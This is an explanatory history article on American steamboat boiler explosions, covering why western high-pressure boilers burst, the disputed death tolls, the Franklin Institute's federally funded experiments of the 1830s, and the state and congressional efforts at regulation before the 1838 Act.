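# Steamboat Boiler Explosions and the First Federal Safety Inspection in the United States

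## Why did steamboat boilers burst, and how many people did they kill?

Steamboats carried most of the passengers and freight of the American interior from the 1810s until railroads began to overtake them in the 1850s. They were powered by boilers, closed iron vessels in which a fire turned water into steam under pressure, and these boilers sometimes burst. By the end of 1848, explosions had killed at least 2,200 people in the United States and perhaps more than 3,200, most of them on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, known as the "western rivers". Congress passed three safety laws in response. The 1838 Act required inspections but gave them little force. The 1852 Act introduced compulsory pressure tests, licences for engineers and pilots, and salaried federal inspectors, and the 1871 Act put those inspectors under a single head. Historians usually treat the first two laws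 as the start of federal safety regulation of private business.

One of the explosions that preceded the 1852 Act destroyed the Knoxville at New Orleans on 17 December 1850. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) draws on the account of Thomas Haldeman, captain of a boat moored nearby. Haldeman had just ordered his own engineer to start when he heard two loud reports and saw the Knoxville, a side-wheeler 200 feet long, come apart. One boiler went through the cabin of the boat alongside and stopped in the ladies' cabin of another. A second boiler landed on the levee, and the iron safe flew over two boats and hit a third. According to Haldeman, the Knoxville's engineer had turned away a boy selling a pamphlet on boiler explosions that same day, saying that he understood his business. *Explosion of the Knoxville*, an entry in James T. Lloyd's steamboat directory of 1856, lists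 three dead crewmen and about sixteen dead passengers, who were never identified. Haldeman counted four boilers on the boat, while Lloyd's entry implies two, and records of these explosions were often this unreliable.

Like many other steamboats, the Knoxville was just leaving the wharf when its boilers burst. The explanation begins with the kind of engine that western boats used.

### The western engine

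Early steamboats on the Hudson and along the Atlantic coast used engines of the type that Boulton and Watt built in England, with steam at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure. Cold water condensed the used steam, leaving a partial vacuum in the cylinder that provided much of the engine's power, so the boiler was under little strain. These engines needed a massive cylinder, a condenser and pumps to serve it, but the eastern boats could carry the weight because they had deep hulls and ran on fairly calm water.

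Western boats had to push against swift currents and over sand bars, in channels that shifted with every flood. The high-pressure engine, which the inventor Oliver Evans patented in 1804, has no condenser. Steam pushes the piston by its own pressure and then escapes into the air, so a small cylinder can do the work of a large one. Western engines ran at 50 to 125 psi at first and at more than 200 psi by the mid-1850s. Louis Hunter, whose *Steamboats on the Western Rivers* (1949) is still the standard history, thought the high-pressure engine crude and wasteful of fuel, but light, powerful, cheap to build and easy to repair. The change from low-pressure engines took about ten years, as engineers gradually raised the steam pressure, began uncoupling the condenser when the river was difficult, and eventually did without it.

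*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the rivers as having plenty of fuel but very little capital or skill. Wood grew along the banks, so wasting it did not matter much. Early Mississippi steamboats lasted about two years on average, which gave owners little reason to pay for fine machinery. Pilots could draw on the long experience of keelboatmen, but there was no similar pool of steam engineers, and some men took charge of an engine after a three-month apprenticeship.

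Shallow water also changed the hull. Builders flattened the bottom, which left no room below for the machinery, so they moved the boilers from the hold to the main deck, with passengers quartered above or beside them. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, credits this design to Henry Shreve, whose Washington of 1816 had a lighter engine and a flatter hull than the boats Robert Fulton had designed for eastern rivers. The Washington also had the first fatal explosion on an American steamboat. On 9 June 1816, during a trial run near Marietta, Ohio, one end of a cylinder blew off and threw scalding water over the crew, who had gathered at the stern to haul in an anchor (*The Future Of An Explosion*, Invention & Technology).

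Many people at the time blamed the explosions entirely on high pressure. Kuenker (2016), in *In the Unlikely Event*, cites the historian John Burke, who attributed the heavier casualties on American boats than on European ones partly to high-pressure engines and partly to larger loads of freight and passengers. Langlois and his co-authors are more doubtful about the role of high pressure. They cite an 1832 House committee report in which explosions of low-pressure boilers, mostly in the East, had injured more people than explosions of high-pressure ones. That comparison would be more informative with a count of how many boats of each kind were running, but it does show that low-pressure boilers were also dangerous.

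### Inside the boiler

By the end of the 1830s western builders had settled on a standard design. A boat carried a row of up to seven boilers, each a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, made of plates a quarter of an inch thick. Boilermakers riveted the plates together and closed the ends with flat pieces called heads, which were made of brittle cast iron in the early years. Two wide iron tubes called flues ran the length of each boiler through the water, and steam collected above the water. Hot gases from the fire at the front travelled back under the boiler, turned, and came forward through the flues to the chimneys. A pipe connected the boilers so that they shared their water.

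Water kept the flues from overheating. Bernhardt gives its usual depth over the top of the flues as only one inch, compared with six or seven inches in a low-pressure boiler and about fourteen in a locomotive.

The force on the shell comes from a short sum. Picture a ring one inch long, cut from the cylinder and split down the middle. The steam pushes the two halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter. Two edges of metal, each as thick as the plate, hold the halves together. Divide the force by the metal that resists it and the result is:

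stress in the plate = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

People tend to double the answer because steam pushes both ways. A writer in Farm Collector, a magazine for enthusiasts of old farm machinery, explains the mistake by pointing out that two equally strong people pulling on opposite ends of a rope strain it no more than one of them would if the other end were tied to a post.

In a boiler 42 inches in diameter with quarter-inch plate, steam at 50 psi puts a stress of 4,200 psi in the iron, and steam at 200 psi puts a stress of 16,800 psi in it. At the 8 psi of an eastern boat, the stress would be 672 psi. Sound wrought iron tears at about 50,000 psi, so solid plate would have a safety margin of about three at 200 psi. The riveted seams were weaker. A single row of rivet holes removes so much metal that the joint holds a little over half of what solid plate would, which cuts the margin to about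 1.7. Some builders used plate three-sixteenths of an inch thick, which reduces the margin at 200 psi to about 1.25, before any allowance for rust, bad iron or heat.

Once a boiler's shell gave way, the water inside did most of the damage. Water under 200 psi stays liquid at nearly 390 degrees Fahrenheit. When the pressure suddenly drops, part of the water turns to steam at once and expands enormously. Bernhardt equates the energy in a cubic foot of boiler water at 60 to 70 psi with that of a pound of gunpowder. The handbook *Steam* quotes an estimate by a Professor Thurston that a two-flue boiler at 100 psi holds enough energy to launch it about two and a half miles into the air.

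Engineers had a few devices for keeping out of trouble:

- **The safety valve** was a plug over a hole in the boiler, held down by a weight on a lever. Take a valve with an opening of four square inches. Steam at 100 psi lifts it with a force of 400 pounds, and a 40-pound weight ten times as far from the hinge as the valve will just hold it shut. Hang a second 40-pound weight beside the first and the valve stays shut until 200 psi. Haldeman complained in 1830 that scarcely one engineer in twenty could do this calculation.
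- **Gauge cocks**, or try-cocks, were taps at different heights on the boiler. The engineer opened them in turn to learn whether water or steam came out. Foaming water could fool him, and an engineer named Charles Hinman argued in 1838 that this had happened before one explosion. Glass tubes that showed the water level became practical only around 1850, when makers found a glass that steam did not cloud.
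- **Fusible alloy** was a mixture of metals, such as lead and tin, made to melt at a chosen temperature. French law had required plates of it on factory boilers since 1823. If the boiler overheated, the plate melted and let the steam out with a loud blast. On a river that meant a boat with no power, and the crew could not fit a new plate until the boiler had cooled.
- **The hydrostatic test**, also French practice, happened in port. Inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and pumped it above the pressure at which it would run. Cold water stores very little energy, so a weak boiler split and leaked and hurt nobody.

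In the first decades nothing obliged an American owner to fit alloy plates or test his boilers.

### How boilers failed

Langlois and his co-authors report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. The cause was the pump that fed water to the boilers, which ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. Raising a fresh head of steam took time, so the crew kept the furnace burning at landings, and the water continued to boil away. With only an inch of water above the flues, a long stop could leave them dry. Iron without water against it can reach a red heat, at which it keeps only a fraction of its strength. To keep the pump running, careful crews turned the paddle wheels slowly at the landing, or steamed in circles while small boats ferried people to and from the shore. A pump with its own engine solved the problem, and such pumps spread in the years before 1852.

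Leaning could also uncover a boat's boiler flues. When passengers or cattle crowded to one side, water ran through the connecting pipe from the boilers on the high side to those on the low side. When the boat righted itself, water flooded back over the hot metal. Many engineers believed that this water flashed into steam too violently for any boiler to hold. Experimenters in Philadelphia tested that idea in the 1830s and rejected it.

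Accident reports describe many boats whose boilers burst just after they set off. The Marquette blew up at New Orleans in July 1845 after a single turn of the wheels, according to a Patent Office report reproduced on US Deadly Events' page *1845 — July 1, Steamboat Marquette Boiler Explosion, New Orleans, LA*. The James Jackson left a landing on the Ohio in 1851 before the crew had filled the boilers, because passengers were complaining about the delay. According to US Deadly Events' page on the James Jackson, a man named Hughes had ordered the fire lowered and gone to breakfast, but he returned to find that someone had built it up. The water was low, and the boilers burst.

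Low water was not a convincing explanation for every explosion, however. The Caledonia exploded on the Mississippi in April 1830, four miles after its last stop. It was heavily loaded, but it was not racing and its steam pressure was ordinary. The Patent Office, in a passage on US Deadly Events' page on the Caledonia, recorded an original defect in one of the boilers. The engineer died in the explosion. Explosions were generally hard to explain because the person who knew most about a boiler's condition was usually standing next to it.

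Defective boilers were fairly common. Bernhardt describes dealers who put fraudulent quality stamps on bad iron, cast iron used where wrought iron was needed, cracks that started at rivet holes, and second-hand boilers with poor patches. Some shells were so thin that they "panted", swelling and shrinking as the engine's valves opened and closed, and engineers drove wedges into the joints to keep the steam in. Much of this happened because owners, builders and captains were short of cash. Many owners thought wrought iron too expensive, and a safety device could cost from tens of dollars to more than $150. The Clipper No. 1, which blew up at Bayou Sara, Louisiana, in 1843, had old boilers, and a Patent Office extract on the boat's US Deadly Events page gives their age as the supposed cause. The boat was also backing away from its mooring, so low water may have contributed.

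Flues failed differently from shells. Steam presses outward on a shell, which tends to keep it round, but inward on a flue. Any dent or oval spot makes the flue easier to crush, and it buckles suddenly. Heat made a collapse more likely, as did a lack of stays, the braces that held the flues in place. A collapse could leave the shell whole and still empty the boiler's scalding contents onto whoever stood nearby, often between one and twenty people. In August 1848, two flues in one boiler collapsed aboard the Edward Bates on the upper Mississippi. US Deadly Events' page on the Edward Bates puts the number of dead at 53, though it also quotes a directory that gives 28. Most of the dead were deck passengers and crew.

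Engineers also raised the pressure on purpose, overloading safety valves or tying up any device that limited the steam. They did this because a boat that lost headway in a strong current could swing onto a rock, a snag (a sunken tree) or another boat, and the engineer might need extra power within seconds. One method was to "pinch" the steam, partly closing the throttle so that pressure built up in the boiler until he needed it. Thomas Bakewell of Cincinnati wrote in 1830 that explosions had become more frequent because engineers were running the same old boilers at higher pressure. Burke blamed the explosions on builders who ignored Oliver Evans's rules of design. Bernhardt answers that Evans had recommended pinching, along with a valve gear that cut the steam off early, and so had encouraged the habit.

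The fear of wrecks was reasonable. Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Steamboat Disasters* cites Hunter's finding that snags and other obstructions caused nearly three-fifths of all steamboat accidents up to 1849, and lists 130 deaths when a snag sank the John Adams in January 1851. A crew that kept extra steam pressure in reserve was therefore accepting a higher risk of explosion to lower the risk of a wreck. Engine crews were going to resist any safety device that removed this reserve, whatever its merits.

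Racing is the best-known cause. Canavit's *Steamboat Racing and Boiler Explosions* explains that the winner reached the next landing first and took the waiting passengers and freight. A reputation for speed also attracted more of both. Bored passengers urged captains to race. According to an 1830 account, one captain jumped onto his safety valve when a rival overtook him and swore that he would beat the other boat or blow up. Some boats did explode while racing, including the St. James, which was racing the California on Lake Pontchartrain in July 1852. That explosion killed 30 to 40 people, according to reports on US Deadly Events' page on the St. James.

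Langlois and his co-authors call racing a "legendary but perhaps debatable" cause of boiler explosions, and the many explosions at docks support their doubt, since those boats were not racing. But competition did much of its harm at landings, where it gave captains reason to keep their fires up and their stops short. The Moselle, the fastest boat on the Ohio, blew up near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838 as it edged away from a raft where it had taken on emigrants. It was not racing at the time, but its captain meant to defend its reputation against a new rival. Onlookers noticed unusually high steam, and one man had gone ashore in protest.

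### Counting the dead

Traffic on the western rivers grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 594 million in 1838, 2 billion in 1852 and 2.8 billion in 1860, according to estimates given by Langlois and his co-authors. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Deaths could therefore rise while the risk to each traveller fell, and whether this happened matters a good deal for judging inspection.

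Nobody kept an official register of the dead in the early decades, so the totals in circulation come from people who later added up reports. In 1840 J. P. Van Tyne sent a congressman a schedule of accidents, which the House printed as *Steamboat Accidents, Loss of Life, &c*. Haldeman, the witness at New Orleans, sent the Commissioner of Patents a tally in 1850. Hunter made his estimates in 1949, and the economist David Denault counted the explosions again in 1993.

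| Who counted | Years | What the count covers | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter, in Langlois and colleagues | 1816–1848 | Explosions, whole country | 3,270 |
| Haldeman, in Bernhardt | 1818–1848 | 233 explosions | 2,563 |
| Denault, in Bernhardt | Roughly the same | Explosions, 79 percent of deaths on the western rivers | 2,221 |
| Van Tyne | 1830–1840 | 185 accidents of every kind | 1,733 |
| Hunter, in Bernhardt | 1807–1853 | Accidents of every kind, upper estimate | 7,000 |

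The first three counts cover nearly the same thing but differ by more than a thousand, mostly because they rely on different evidence. Hunter worked from newspapers and government reports, while Denault checked such reports against later directories of vessels, which tend to give lower figures. For example, US Deadly Events' page on the Louisiana, which blew up at New Orleans in November 1849, lists 86 dead in the directories that Denault used and 150 to 200 in most newspapers and in Lloyd. For the Moselle, White gives 81 dead and Langlois and his co-authors give 151, while the account in Invention & Technology reports more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors, which implies more than 180 deaths.

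Editors printed guesses on the first day and seldom corrected them. But the low figures are also flawed, because boats carried crowds on deck whose names no clerk had written down, and many of the bodies were lost in the river. A count limited to well-documented deaths will miss people like the passengers of the Knoxville.

Several entries in Van Tyne's schedule list "unknown", "several" or "many" deaths, which add nothing to his total of 1,733. He also attributed only 72 deaths to explosions before 1830, although by other accounts the explosions on just two boats, the Aetna in 1824 and the Teche in 1825, killed about 73. His total does not measure deaths from boiler explosions because it includes every sort of accident, and 300 of the deaths came from one collision, the Monmouth's in 1837.

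Hunter meant 7,000 as an upper limit on deaths from snags, fires, collisions and boilers combined, though writers sometimes quote it as the toll for explosions alone. Bernhardt assigns about 72 percent of it to explosions, which would make some 5,000 deaths. That is well beyond any direct count, and it is hard to reconcile with his own remark that loss of power in swift water had drowned many more passengers than boilers had killed.

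For explosions alone up to 1848, Denault's figure of 2,221 deaths is the best documented, though probably a little low, and Hunter's 3,270 is a sensible upper limit. All three counts of explosions end just before some very deadly years. Multiplying Denault's yearly death rates by the traffic gives about 770 more deaths on the western rivers between 1849 and 1852, including 256 in 1850, when the Knoxville exploded.

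## What did the first federally funded experiments on boilers find?

When the Helen McGregor blew up at Memphis in February 1830, engineers disagreed about why boilers burst, and their explanations called for different remedies. The simplest explanation was that the steam pressure had exceeded what the iron could withstand because the plate was thin, worn or badly riveted. Some engineers doubted that ordinary steam pressure could do so much damage and looked for a more violent cause.

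Hydrogen was a popular explanation for the explosions. Red-hot iron can pull the oxygen out of steam, leaving hydrogen. Witnesses to several explosions had reported a blue flame, which suggested that gas had collected in the boiler and caught fire. In a related theory, lightning or a similar electrical discharge ignited the gas.

The "flash" theory, that boilers exploded when water washed back over a dry flue and burst into steam, was closer to what engineers saw at landings. James Renwick, a professor at Columbia College in New York, thought that opening the safety valve could set off the same burst of steam, because the sudden drop in pressure would make the water foam up and strike the hot sides of the boiler. Bernhardt quotes a warning from Alexander Dallas Bache, the Philadelphia scientist who would run the government's experiments, that opening the valve by hand "may be the very means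 of producing an explosion". If Renwick was right, an engineer who responded to low water by opening the valve might kill everyone aboard.

### Ingham's money

The Franklin Institute was a Philadelphia society of craftsmen, manufacturers and scientists, founded in 1824 to bring science to the mechanical trades. In 1827 it offered a silver medal for a way to make boilers less likely to explode, but nobody won it. In May 1830 one of its founders, the chemistry professor William Keating, persuaded the managers to appoint a committee of seventeen. Its members included Matthias Baldwin, who later built locomotives, and Bache, a 23-year-old great-grandson of Benjamin Franklin who taught physics and chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania.

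The committee could not afford experiments. The Institute had just finished a costly series of tests on waterpower, and its members feared that the public would not pay for another so soon, so the committee sent out questionnaires to look for patterns in the answers. The Franklin Institute's *Explosions of Steam Boilers* lists some of the letters that came back in 1830. One was from a man connected with the Caledonia, which had exploded that April, and three were from Matthew Robinson of New Albany, Indiana.

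Samuel Ingham, the Secretary of the Treasury, was also investigating boiler accidents, unaware of the Philadelphia committee's work. The House had instructed him that May to report on them, and he had hired one investigator for the Atlantic coast and another for the Mississippi Valley. Steamboat owners and officers refused to help either of them. According to Invention & Technology, Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper in late August and wrote to say that he had money to spend. Bache drew up a list of experiments and estimated their cost at about $1,500, and Ingham approved them.

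Historians often call this funding the first federal grant for scientific research, a description that Langlois and colleagues take from a 1957 book. The description is accurate if it means money for a private body to do research, since the government had already paid for its own surveys and expeditions.

### The test boilers

One group on the committee studied how boilers made steam and how they burst, and another, under the chemist Walter Johnson, studied the strength of boiler metals. Bache supervised both groups and seems to have carried out most of the steam experiments himself.

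The experiments used two small boilers. One was a glass cylinder, 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends, so that the experimenters could watch the water boil. The other was iron, 3 feet long and 1 foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers in the water and steam, and a water-level gauge. In the glass boiler, Bache's group could compare the gauge reading with the actual water level. The committee concluded that gauge cocks were inadequate, but a practical glass gauge was still more than ten years away.

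The group tested the flash theory by injecting water into a boiler full of dry steam, meaning steam that was hotter than the boiling point at its pressure and contained no water droplets. The pressure fell, and it fell further as they injected more water. This happened because turning a pound of cold water into steam takes about as much heat as a pound of steam would give up in cooling by more than 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The injected water therefore chilled the steam, and this lowered the pressure more than the extra vapour raised it.

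That ruled out hot steam as the source of the flash, but red-hot iron can deliver far more heat. Johnson measured its effect by plunging heated iron into water and working out how much steam each weight of metal produced at each temperature. He found that nine pounds of red-hot iron would make about one pound of steam. Bernhardt reports that, by Johnson's calculation, the pressure in a typical boiler would reach 906 psi if water suddenly covered its dry flues again, which is more than any western boiler could have held.

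The figure is best treated as an upper limit, since it assumes that a large area of red-hot metal gives up its heat all at once. Still, the danger looks real by Johnson's ratio. A strip of quarter-inch flue a foot wide and 32 feet long weighs about 320 pounds. If all of it were red hot, it could raise some 35 pounds of steam, roughly what the whole steam space of a western boiler held at 100 psi. The committee's injection tests and Johnson's measurements support different conclusions, so together they do not clearly refute the flash theory, though the committee is often credited with doing so. The safest reading is that water sprayed into hot steam was harmless, but water washing over a red-hot flue might not have been.

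The committee firmly concluded that water did not break up into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler and then explode. Langlois and his co-authors quote John Burke, who considered the proof conclusive. Chemistry supports the committee's conclusion, because even if a hot flue did make a little hydrogen, the iron that split the steam would keep the oxygen, leaving the hydrogen nothing to burn in. Without an explosive mixture for a spark to ignite, the electrical theory also lost much of its appeal.

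In some of the tests, the group blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia. Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion, but the boiler still exploded when the experimenters raised the pressure gradually. This mattered because pressure rises gradually when a boat sits at a landing with its fires lit and its safety valve overloaded. The result also meant that a steamboat explosion could be explained without a blue flame or a flash of steam.

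### Metals that melt and metals that tear

Bache wanted a device that would react to heat, because he thought the safety valve, which responded only to pressure, acted too late. Thermometers were no use on a steamboat because they could not sound an alarm and were fragile, even when sealed inside gun barrels, as French scientists had done to protect theirs from the steam. Plates of fusible alloy seemed more promising. The French plates were 8 to 10 inches square and at most 0.15 inches thick, and each covered a one-inch hole in the boiler.

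In April 1831 Bache wrote that experience had shown these plates to be reliable. He proposed mounting one beneath a safety valve that was locked open. When the plate melted, steam would roar out through the valve, and the captain could then shut the valve with a key and keep enough pressure to reach a landing. Because French engineers had been caught pouring cold water on their plates to stop them from melting, his design put the apparatus at the front of the boiler, in full view of the passengers. Bernhardt is not sure anyone built it.

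The experiments showed that Bache had been too confident. As the alloy softened, steam pressure forced out some of its constituents, and the remaining metal no longer melted at the intended temperature. Bache recommended enclosing the alloy in a metal tube that would conduct heat to it but shield it from the pressure. Officials later interpreted this recommendation as requiring the "safety guard", a device invented by Cadwallader Evans that engineers came to hate.

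Bernhardt argues that the whole programme was aimed at such an alarm almost from the beginning, and that historians have been wrong to see the tests as a scattered search for causes. He admits that the reports never state this strategy and that he inferred it from the choice of experiments. The work on heat and alloys fits his reading well, but the work on metals fits less easily, since it took nearly seven years and would have been useful to boilermakers even if no one fitted an alarm.

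Nobody in the United States had done systematic research on the strength of materials before, so Johnson had to design his own machines. They pulled apart samples of wrought iron, cast iron, cast steel and copper at a range of high temperatures. Tests on overheated boilers also showed that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that had no water against it. In 1830, while repairing the low-pressure boat Legislator after an explosion in New York harbour, the engineer Eben Lester had similarly found that the iron was hard and brittle where it had been most exposed to the fire.

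Johnson also set out the forces on a cylindrical boiler. The steam tries to push the flat ends off, with a force equal to the pressure times the area of the end. The metal all the way round the shell resists it. Leaving out the flues, which also help to hold the ends on, the sum is:

stress along the boiler = pressure × radius ÷ (2 × thickness)

The stress that tends to pull the ends of a cylindrical boiler apart is half the stress that tends to split the shell lengthwise. In a 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch iron plate at 200 psi, the two stresses are 8,400 and 16,800 psi. A sound shell should therefore tear along its length, and a boilermaker with time to double-rivet only some of the seams should choose the lengthwise ones.

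### What the committee asked for

The Franklin Institute published its first report of the experiments in 1836, in 84 pages with six plates, and the Department of the Treasury sent the Institute's findings to Congress the same year in its *Letter from the Secretary of the Treasury*. Johnson's report on metals followed in 1837. In its general report, the committee agreed with the common opinion that careless or incompetent engineers caused many explosions, but it did not conclude that better engineers would be enough. It asked Congress to set up a system for inspecting and certifying boilers, with penalties for owners and crews who broke the rules. It also wanted minimum standards for safety devices, boiler operation and the qualifications of the men in charge.

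These proposals influenced the 1838 Act, but the research behind them was little known on the rivers. Apart from instalments in the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed. Langlois et al. find that the men who debated changes to the 1838 Act were still confused about why boilers exploded.

Some practical men did not want theoretical explanations. Charles Hinman, the engineer who blamed foaming water for an explosion in 1838, promised to "carefully avoid the tide of theory entirely". He was answering three "very learned gentlemen", two of them professors, who held that slowly rising steam pressure had burst the boilers while there was plenty of water in them. The quarry tests had already shown that their explanation was possible, but could not show that it was correct in this case.

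Congress was also paying for more tests. Two acts passed in the summer of 1838 ordered examinations of inventions meant to prevent explosions, and Van Buren sent the Navy's report on them to the Senate with his *Special Message* of January 1839. By 1848, inventors had submitted more than 400 designs for safety guards to the Patent Office.

That year the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, made a new study of explosions. His report, dated 30 December 1848, came out in 1849 with long extracts from the Institute's work, which was by then more than ten years old. The government printed 10,000 copies, twenty times as many as in 1836. Langlois and his co-authors think 1849 was arguably a turning point in popular understanding of steam. The print run is good evidence that the findings were now easy to obtain, but weaker evidence that engineers read them. In December 1850 the engineer of the Knoxville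 refused a pamphlet on the subject.

Some of the results stayed obscure for longer. A writer in Scientific American, a magazine founded in 1845, looked for figures on how much water an overheated boiler could turn into steam. He found none in his books and started his own experiments, although Congress had printed Johnson's tables on the question in 1832. The electrical theory lasted even longer. *Boiler Explosions*, a page in an online museum of heating, lists a magazine article written to refute it in March 1872.

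### Redfield's shortcut

William Redfield, an engineer and steamboat agent, thought much of this argument about causes was unnecessary, because a boiler bursts when the steam pressure exceeds the strength of the iron, whatever the reason. His *Letter to the secretary of the Treasury*, which the House printed in 1838 among its documents on steam engines, recommended building stronger boilers and hiring qualified engineers to run them. Redfield had a commercial interest and opposed federal regulation, but his advice was sound engineering. A rusty patch or a second weight on the valve could burst a boiler with a safety margin of 1.25, while a thicker boiler would survive both.

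The quarry tests support him, since rising pressure alone produced an explosion. So does Bernhardt's account of the following decades, in which explosions became rarer as builders used stronger materials. David Denault, whom Bernhardt cites, describes a general shift from looking for causes to building boilers with extra strength. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from stronger iron, though, because pumps that kept boilers filled at landings spread over the same period. Langlois and his co-authors suggest that the pumps may have mattered most. They also think the government's research may have saved more lives than its inspectors did, which is harder to test.

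Low water is the weak point in Redfield's case. He acknowledged that a shortage of water was always dangerous and always damaged the boiler. Thicker plate could not make a red-hot flue safe, and gauge cocks, the taps used to check the water level, could mislead even a qualified engineer. The committee had shown this with a glass boiler in Philadelphia, but few of the men who depended on gauge cocks ever saw its report.

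## Why did Congress not act until 1838?

Philadelphia's city council took up the problem of boiler explosions in 1817, thirteen years before the Franklin Institute formed its committee there. The council appointed a panel to make the steamboats that used the city's wharves safer. The panel consulted scientists but could not decide why boilers burst. According to Invention & Technology, it recommended three precautions anyway. Every boat should have two safety valves, one locked so the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors should test boilers under pressure, as gunmakers tested barrels. Builders should include a weak wall or roof, as gunpowder makers did, to direct the force of an explosion away from people.

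The council decided that a city could not solve the problem alone and sent the recommendations to the Pennsylvania legislature, which ignored them. Congress did not require the locked valve and the pressure test until 35 years later.

### Who controlled the rivers?

In 1817 it was also unclear whether a state could regulate steamboats. New York had granted Robert Fulton and his backer Robert Livingston a monopoly of steam navigation on its waters, and neighbouring states resented it. *Diary of Charles Francis Adams* describes the company seizing a steamboat that came in from New Jersey, and other states shutting out New York's boats in return. When the dispute reached the Supreme Court, one lawyer talked so wildly about the states separating that the diarist's father, Secretary of State John Quincy Adams, walked out.

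Aaron Ogden ran a ferry between New Jersey and New York City under a licence from New York's steamboat monopoly. His former partner Thomas Gibbons started a rival ferry on the same route with only a federal licence, issued under a 1793 law on the coasting trade. New York's courts sided with Ogden, but in March 1824 the Supreme Court reversed them in Gibbons v. Ogden. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the power of Congress to regulate commerce among the states included navigation, and that New York's monopoly had to give way to the federal licence.

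The states kept some power over steamboats after Gibbons v. Ogden, although White concludes that the decision left them no means of control. Daniel Webster, arguing for Gibbons, had said that only Congress could regulate interstate commerce. Marshall saw force in the argument but did not rest his decision on it, and he listed inspection laws among those that states could still pass. Several states went on to pass steamboat safety laws. The decision did give Congress a firm basis for regulating steamboats, which it could do by attaching conditions to the federal licence they had to carry.

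### The bill of 1824

Within eleven weeks, Congress had a reason to use this power. On 15 May 1824 the Aetna blew up in New York harbour, killing 13 of the 34 people aboard. Unlike most eastern boats, it had high-pressure boilers. A House resolution called for an inquiry into denying certificates of navigation to high-pressure boats. Such a ban would have stopped most traffic on the western rivers. Samuel Vinton of Ohio told his colleagues that "a country agitated with terror and dismay looks to us for protection".

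The House *Report of the Committee on Commerce* accompanied a bill to regulate steamboats and protect their passengers. According to Bernhardt, the committee copied its recommendations word for word from a British parliamentary report of 1817. The recommendations were to license boats, make boilers of copper or wrought iron instead of cast iron, require inspections that included a pressure test, and fit two safety valves set to open at the highest pressure allowed. Bernhardt's summary includes no ban on high-pressure engines. The bill died because the session ended on 27 May, twelve days after the explosion, before members had time to consider it.

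The Treasury Department sent Congress information on steamboat accidents in 1825. White reports that Treasury Secretary William Crawford advised against any law that went beyond fines because he thought it would do more harm than good. White also found a newspaper notice of another steamboat bill that died on the House floor that year, but the bill's contents are unknown.

### What the states could do

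Alabama passed the first state law requiring steamboat inspections in 1826. By then, according to one calculation, 41 percent of all steamboats ever built had sunk or been destroyed. Louisiana, Indiana, Kentucky, Illinois and Wisconsin passed similar laws over the next decade. In March 1840, the Senate Committee on Commerce also named New York among the states that had acted long before Congress. In Alabama, coroners held inquests and prosecutors indicted steamboat officers, which Bernhardt thinks helped establish a habit of blaming the crew and ignoring the machinery.

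A bill that the Illinois House passed on 20 July 1837 shows what such a law could contain. Its text is in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, then a member of that House. The bill required owners to provide a competent crew and a "substantial and sufficient" engine and boilers. Officers had to keep the boat level, especially at landings, and passengers had to stand where the officers told them. These rules made sense because a leaning boat could uncover its flues. Officers whose neglect of the rules killed someone were guilty of manslaughter. The bill also banned racing, and a captain whose race led to a death could go to prison for up to ten years.

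But the bill provided no inspector and no test of the boilers, so it relied on officers' fear of punishment after an accident. The punishment was also hard to enforce. The state was to publish the law in newspapers in St. Louis, Louisville and Cincinnati, all outside Illinois, presumably because the owners and officers were there. A boat going from Pittsburgh to New Orleans passed the shores of eleven states. Hunter, whom Bernhardt cites, thought it practically impossible to enforce state rules against offenders under such conditions. A state with strict inspections could also have driven boats to land on the opposite bank, hurting its own merchants.

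Cities had even less reach. The steam packet *Home* broke up off Cape Hatteras in October 1837 on its way from New York to Charleston. Charleston then passed an ordinance for inspecting steamboats, according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. But the city could inspect boats only in its own harbour, after those from New York had already made the voyage.

### The bill of 1832

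The Helen McGregor blew up at Memphis on the morning of 24 February 1830, just as it left the waterfront. Between 400 and 500 people were on board, many of them crowded onto the deck above the boilers. Estimates of the dead range from 30 to 60. White says all the dead were on the wharf, which is hard to believe given the crowd on deck. According to Langlois and colleagues, 1830 was the most dangerous year on the western rivers between 1825 and 1860, relative to traffic.

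The House responded by asking the Secretary of the Treasury for a report, which led to the Philadelphia experiments. Customs officers also sent questionnaires to owners, captains and crews, who suspected that the questions would lead to restrictions. Many forms came back incomplete. Charles Kinsey, a customs surveyor, tried repeatedly in 1831 to look over one boat in New York harbour, but each time the captain was away or unwell. Others sent the Treasury proposals, including Charles Mapes, an army major who wanted a national academy for steam engineers, with monthly pay, commissions, and uniforms with their own official buttons.

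A House select committee reported on 18 May 1832, and its findings also appeared the next year in the U.S. Senate's *Reports and documents upon the subject of the explosions of steamboat boilers*. The committee wrote that whether a vessel used wind or steam, and whether its engine worked at high or low pressure, were "questions with which it is believed Congress have nothing to do". Even if the Constitution allowed Congress to decide such things, the committee was not sure that doing so would be wise. Yet it proposed that the President or the Secretary of the Treasury appoint inspectors at points along the navigable rivers. The two positions are compatible if owners could choose their engines and the government could check that those engines were sound.

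The bill provided for inspections at federal expense and made it illegal to build up steam at a stop without enough water in the boilers. The second rule addressed what was probably the most common cause of explosions, and crews could have obeyed it by keeping their pumps running. Congress did not pass the bill. Bernhardt considers ignorance about the causes of explosions the greatest obstacle to regulation in these years, and cites Hunter's view that disagreement among engineers and scientists held back legislation. The experiments in Philadelphia were still under way, which gave members of Congress a respectable reason to wait.

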